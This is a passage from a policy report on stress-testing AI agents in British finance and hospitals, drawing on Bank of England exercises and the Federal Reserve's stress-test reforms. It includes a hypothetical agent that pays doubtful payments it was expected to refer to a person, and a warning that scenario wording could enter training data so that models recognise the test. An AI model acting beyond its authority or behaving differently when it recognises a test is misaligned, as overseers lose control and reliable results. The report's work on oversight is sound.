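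The most useful result was that some investors expected loans that banks would not give. More than half of the participating fund managers counted extra repo among the ways they could raise urgent cash. According to the banks' answers, over a third of those managers, or more than one in six of all the fund managers in the exercise, had at least one fund that no participating bank would have given extra repo.

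The Bank could see this because it had asked both sides about the same relationship. It gave banks the names of participating clients and asked whether they would renew or increase each client's existing loan. Banks would have renewed almost all the loans but increased fewer than one in five. They had the money to lend more, but they were worried about which client might default next. Each bank's caution was reasonable on its own, as were the fund managers' plans, and no firm could have found the conflict from its own records.

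This finding should also stay useful for longer than the totals. The £94 billion figure depends on one shock and on what firms held on one day, whereas a false belief about who will lend would do harm in almost any rush for cash. The problem is also fairly easy to fix, because a fund manager who knows about it can arrange another source of cash before a crisis.

Some mismatches were harmless. For example, banks expected the margin they must deposit with central counterparties to rise much more than the counterparties themselves expected. The median bank estimate was nine times the counterparty's. Banks had based their estimates on recent crises, which the counterparties' models already allowed for. In a less familiar shock, relying on recent crises could lead banks to underestimate the increase.

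These answers were all predictions, so Borio and colleagues' doubts about firms' replies apply here too. A bank writing to its regulator might want to look careful, and a fund manager might want to look resourceful. Either motive would exaggerate the gap. The finding that funds expected too much repo is more credible than the exact fraction.

### The operational tests of 2022 and 2024

The Bank's operational tests grew out of drills and a pilot. In 2019, the authorities and 29 firms rehearsed their response to a cyber attack and a long outage at a major global bank (Data Protection Report, *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise*, 2019). The FPC then decided to build on a 2019 pilot test by adding second-round effects (FStech, *UK banks to face tougher BoE ‘cyber stress test’*).

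The 2022 test used the scenario in which an attacker with inside help changed payees' details at two firms. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, explain that the test assumed the attack had already succeeded, so no firm could reply that its defences would have stopped it. In the scenario, staff confirmed the attack outside business hours. Firms worked on paper and could adapt the details to their own systems as long as the scenario stayed severe. There was no pass mark.

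Firms needed to act together quickly, but the late hour meant that the industry's committees might not be able to decide in time. Breeden and Mackinnon encouraged the industry to write playbooks and to agree in advance who would have the authority to decide if a committee could not. They also wanted firms to test whether they could reroute payments at scale, and to prepare tools for checking corrupted records against clean data.

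The test also changed the FPC's deadline for payments. Besides the exception for firms that would do more harm by rushing, the committee made one for firms that cannot restore a service until a third party recovers. This is fair to a single bank whose payment system is down, but when a shared model fails, every organisation that depends on it could claim the exception. The organisers of an agent test should count how many would, because people could go unpaid even if every claim were reasonable.

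According to Financial Institutions News, in 2024 the Bank gave firms three versions of an attack on settlement: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. A suspected failure is a good starting point for an agent scenario, since the first sign of trouble may be a few strange payments. Firms then have to decide whether to disconnect from a partner before they know whether it is dangerous. If they all disconnect completely, they may stop the service themselves. The test showed that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that they could keep the connections whose risks they could accept. A bank might, for example, block free-text messages from a partner's agents but still accept payment instructions in fixed fields.

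After the 2024 test, the FPC widened the purpose of the tests. The Bank of England says that one of the new aims is to help firms mature in their role as "systemic risk managers", and that it will invite all systemically important firms to take part in rotation. The Bank also published a method firms can use to work out how an operational failure might turn into a financial crisis.

### Asking both sides about agents

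A test of AI agents needs participants from organisations that use agents, vendors that build the agent software, companies that supply the models, and cloud companies. Like the Bank's exercise, it also needs people from outside these groups. Maintainers of open-source tools and consultants who repair systems after incidents would be good choices.

Model companies may well refuse to take part. If one refuses, the organisers can assume it has no spare capacity and publish that assumption, which would give a company that does have spare capacity a reason to disclose it.

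The sample questions below are paired, like the Bank's questions about repo. In the scenario, Model 1 starts giving wrong answers at 10 a.m. on payday, and its provider withdraws it at 10:30.

| Ask the organisation using agents | Ask another participant | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| How would you learn that the answers were wrong? | Model provider: when would you warn customers, and how? | Each is waiting for the other to raise the alarm |
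| How many minutes would it take to stop your agents? | Agent vendor: how long for one customer, and for all of them? | Agents keep acting after managers think they have stopped |
| Which back-up model would you use, and for how many tasks an hour? | Back-up provider: how many would you accept from this customer if others arrived too? | The back-up slows down or turns customers away |
| Which cloud region does your back-up depend on? | Cloud company: could you add capacity there, and whose work would you delay? | One customer's back-up disrupts another's |
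| Which partners' agents would you disconnect? | Partners: what would you still send? | Work arrives that nobody handles |
| Who would take over by hand? | Staffing company: have you promised the same people to anyone else? | Several plans depend on the same staff |

Organisers should add up the answers as well as match them. For a back-up model,

shortfall = total tasks that users expect to send − tasks that the provider would accept

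If 30 firms each plan to send 3,000 tasks an hour to Model 2 and its provider would accept 35,000 in total, the shortfall is 55,000 tasks an hour. Each firm could still truthfully report that Model 2 had room for its 3,000.

For every question about what an agent would do, the organisers need both a manager's prediction and a test result. The manager writes down the prediction and gives it to a third party, who holds it until the firm has run a copy of the agent on the same material. Suppose a manager predicts that the agent will refer every doubtful payment to a person, but it does so in only 31 of 50 runs and pays in the other 19. The manager has overestimated how often the agent would refer payments by 38 percentage points. A single firm can address its own gap, but if most managers are wrong in the same direction, the authority should treat it as a sector-wide problem and start round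 two with those wrong payments already sent.

### Holding the data and keeping to a timetable

The combined answers would be useful to an attacker, because they show which component to attack and who could not recover. They are also commercially sensitive. Rival providers could break competition law by telling each other about their spare capacity and customers, so each participant should send its answers only to the authority.

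British regulators must by law protect confidential information about firms, but they can publish summaries that do not identify anyone. In its 2024 report, the Bank named the participants but removed the scale from a chart of their margin estimates so that nobody could match an estimate to a firm. The organisers of an agent test could replace names with codes, let only a few staff hold the key, and publish no figure based on fewer than five firms. They should avoid storing the data in a cloud service that the scenario disables, or summarising it with a participant's model.

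The first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, according to the dates on the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. Agents would change too much in that time, so the timetable below takes half a year. It assumes that an earlier survey has covered most of the dependency map.

| Weeks | Organisers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Choose the service and its limits, and agree the rules for data | Name a senior manager and an engineer |
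| 5–8 | Complete the map and write the opening event | Check their row of the map and build a safe copy of their agents |
| 9–11 | Send the opening event and the question sheet | Submit predictions, then run the agents and answer the questions |
| 12–15 | Match the answers, talk to outsiders and write round two | Explain answers that conflict with others |
| 16 | Run round two live, with part of it at night | Respond with the staff who would really be on duty |
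| 17–20 | Repeat the runs for any model that has changed | Correct their row of the map |
| 21–24 | Tell each participant privately what it misjudged | Propose repairs, with dates |
| 25–26 | Publish the findings | Begin the repairs |
| 52 | Check the repairs and rerun the agents | Show evidence that they work |

### Turning findings into repairs

The FPC, which would oversee such a test, has little power to order firms to fix the weaknesses it finds. It can direct regulators to use a short list of tools, mostly for capital and mortgages, and can make recommendations on other matters. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, have more power over individual firms.

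| Repair | When it would help | Who could require it in British finance |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A back-up cannot serve everyone who plans to use it | Regulators, for the four designated cloud companies; for most model companies, only customers through their contracts |
| A second provider | A firm has no way to work without one model | The PRA and FCA, through rules on outsourcing and resilience |
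| Limits on agents' authority | Agents can do more harm than staff can undo before someone steps in | The firm itself, or the PRA or FCA by imposing a requirement on it |
| A market-wide stop | Reactions spread faster than firms can stop them one by one | Exchanges, for trading on them; the FCA, for particular shares and bonds; nobody, for agents in general |
| Manual drills | Staff can no longer do the agents' work | The firm's board, or the PRA and FCA through rules on testing |

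The largest gap is the lack of a power to stop agents everywhere. Firms that trade by algorithm in Britain must already be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and the Bank can give directions to the payment systems it supervises. But an agent that moves spare cash may belong to a manufacturer that no financial regulator supervises. The manufacturer's bank could block the transfers, so banks are the most practical place for such a stop. A stop may do no good, however, if it also removes the buyers, as the earlier calculation showed.

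Hospitals have fewer options. The health service in England already expects them to hold a live emergency exercise at least every three years, and one of those could easily include a day without agents. But the financial regulators' powers over critical suppliers do not extend to a model that only hospitals use. Hospitals would have more bargaining power if a group of them wrote the same demand for reserved capacity into their contracts.

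Taking part in the Bank's operational tests is voluntary, but firms may still have to act on what they learn. The March 2023 letter from Breeden and Mackinnon connected the 2022 test's findings to rules that already applied. By March 2025, firms had to show that they could keep important services within their own impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. If they couldn't, the Bank expected them to invest until they could. A test of agents could work the same way. Firms would not be graded on the exercise, but a separate rule would require them to fix serious weaknesses.

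Voluntary repairs tend not to last. The Bank of England found that money market funds, where investors keep cash they may need quickly, held larger reserves than in 2020. No rule required those reserves, and the Bank warned that such resilience could fade as recent crises were forgotten. Firms may likewise be tempted to save money by dropping an idle back-up model in the first year without a failure.

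Repairs can also create a new shared weakness. If twenty firms respond to the findings by signing with the same second provider, they recreate the problem of many firms relying on one back-up. The organisers should therefore collect all the repair plans and rerun the scenario as if the repairs were in place, before any firm spends much money.

Authorities can sometimes fill a gap themselves. After the 2024 findings, the Bank pointed to a new facility for lending directly to eligible non-bank firms if the gilt market stopped working properly, but it has no similar way to relieve a shortage of working AI models.

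### Publishing the test and setting a pass mark

How much of a test to publish is harder to decide when the results have consequences for firms, as they do in the United States. The Federal Reserve uses its annual test to set each large bank's stress capital buffer, which is capital required above the minimum. Hintze (2026) traces the latest changes to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs complained that the regulator's opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results.

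In October 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its models and scenarios every year and inviting comments on them (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). The following February, it left the capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). The June results showed the smallest fall in the largest banks' total capital since a 2020 reform of the test (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026).

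The Fed made the changes final on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. It will ask for comments on scenarios and models each year and average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The averaging will start in 2028, according to the Chinese news article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). The Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about half as volatile from year to year without materially changing their overall level.

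The banks have a reasonable case. A hidden model may contain a mistake that nobody outside the regulator can find, and a bank that must hold billions more in capital can fairly ask why. Public comments may also provide data that the regulator lacks.

But a bank that can see the model can choose assets whose losses the model underestimates. Suppose the published model assumes that loans of type X lose 2% in a recession and loans of type Y lose 3%, while the true losses would be 4% and 3%. A bank with £50 billion of each would lose £2.5 billion in the test and £3.5 billion in a real recession. If it moved everything into X, its loss in the test would fall to £2 billion and its real loss would rise to £4 billion. Other banks could see the same opportunity, so they might all end up holding X. Keeping the model secret only partly prevents this, because banks can guess a good deal about it from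 their results each year.

Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote in September, also objects that comment periods slow the test down. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) wrote that they would cause the tests to "stagnate", and cited the frozen buffers as evidence that this was already happening. The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports that concern, because their regulator had to publish its model, including the parameters, and never refitted it. Barr also complained that the Fed had made the 2026 test milder by changing its models. That could help explain the small fall in capital in June, but so could stronger banks, and the result alone is poor evidence that anyone gamed the test.

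Much of the pressure to publish comes from the pass mark, or from the capital that depends on the result. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr has favoured non-binding tests combined with higher minimum capital and more use of supervisors' judgment. It also reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Appel's proposal is close to the Bank of England's exploratory approach.

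The European Central Bank ran a test that assumed a successful cyber attack on each bank's core databases. It tested 109 banks and examined 28 of them more closely, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks strengths and gaps* explains that the results informed the ECB's supervision of the banks but did not affect their capital.

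A pass mark for AI agents would immediately encourage firms to game the test. If a regulator scored firms on how many suppliers they had, a firm could raise its score by signing with a second vendor that resold the same model. Publishing one preferred set of safeguards could also lead every firm to buy the same product. An exploratory test gives firms less reason to do either, and less reason to sue for the details.

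Before the exercise, the organisers could publish the method, the questions and the limits for the service, but keep secret which component will fail, when it will fail, and the wording of any notice that agents will read. Tests of agents need this secrecy for a reason that tests of banks do not, because wording that appears online may enter the training data of the next models, which could then recognise it, much as Gemini recognised the false Associated Press tweet. After the exercise, the organisers should publish the scenario and write a new one for next time. In the meantime, a few outside experts with no stake in the result could see everything in confidence and tell Parliament publicly whether the test was severe enough.
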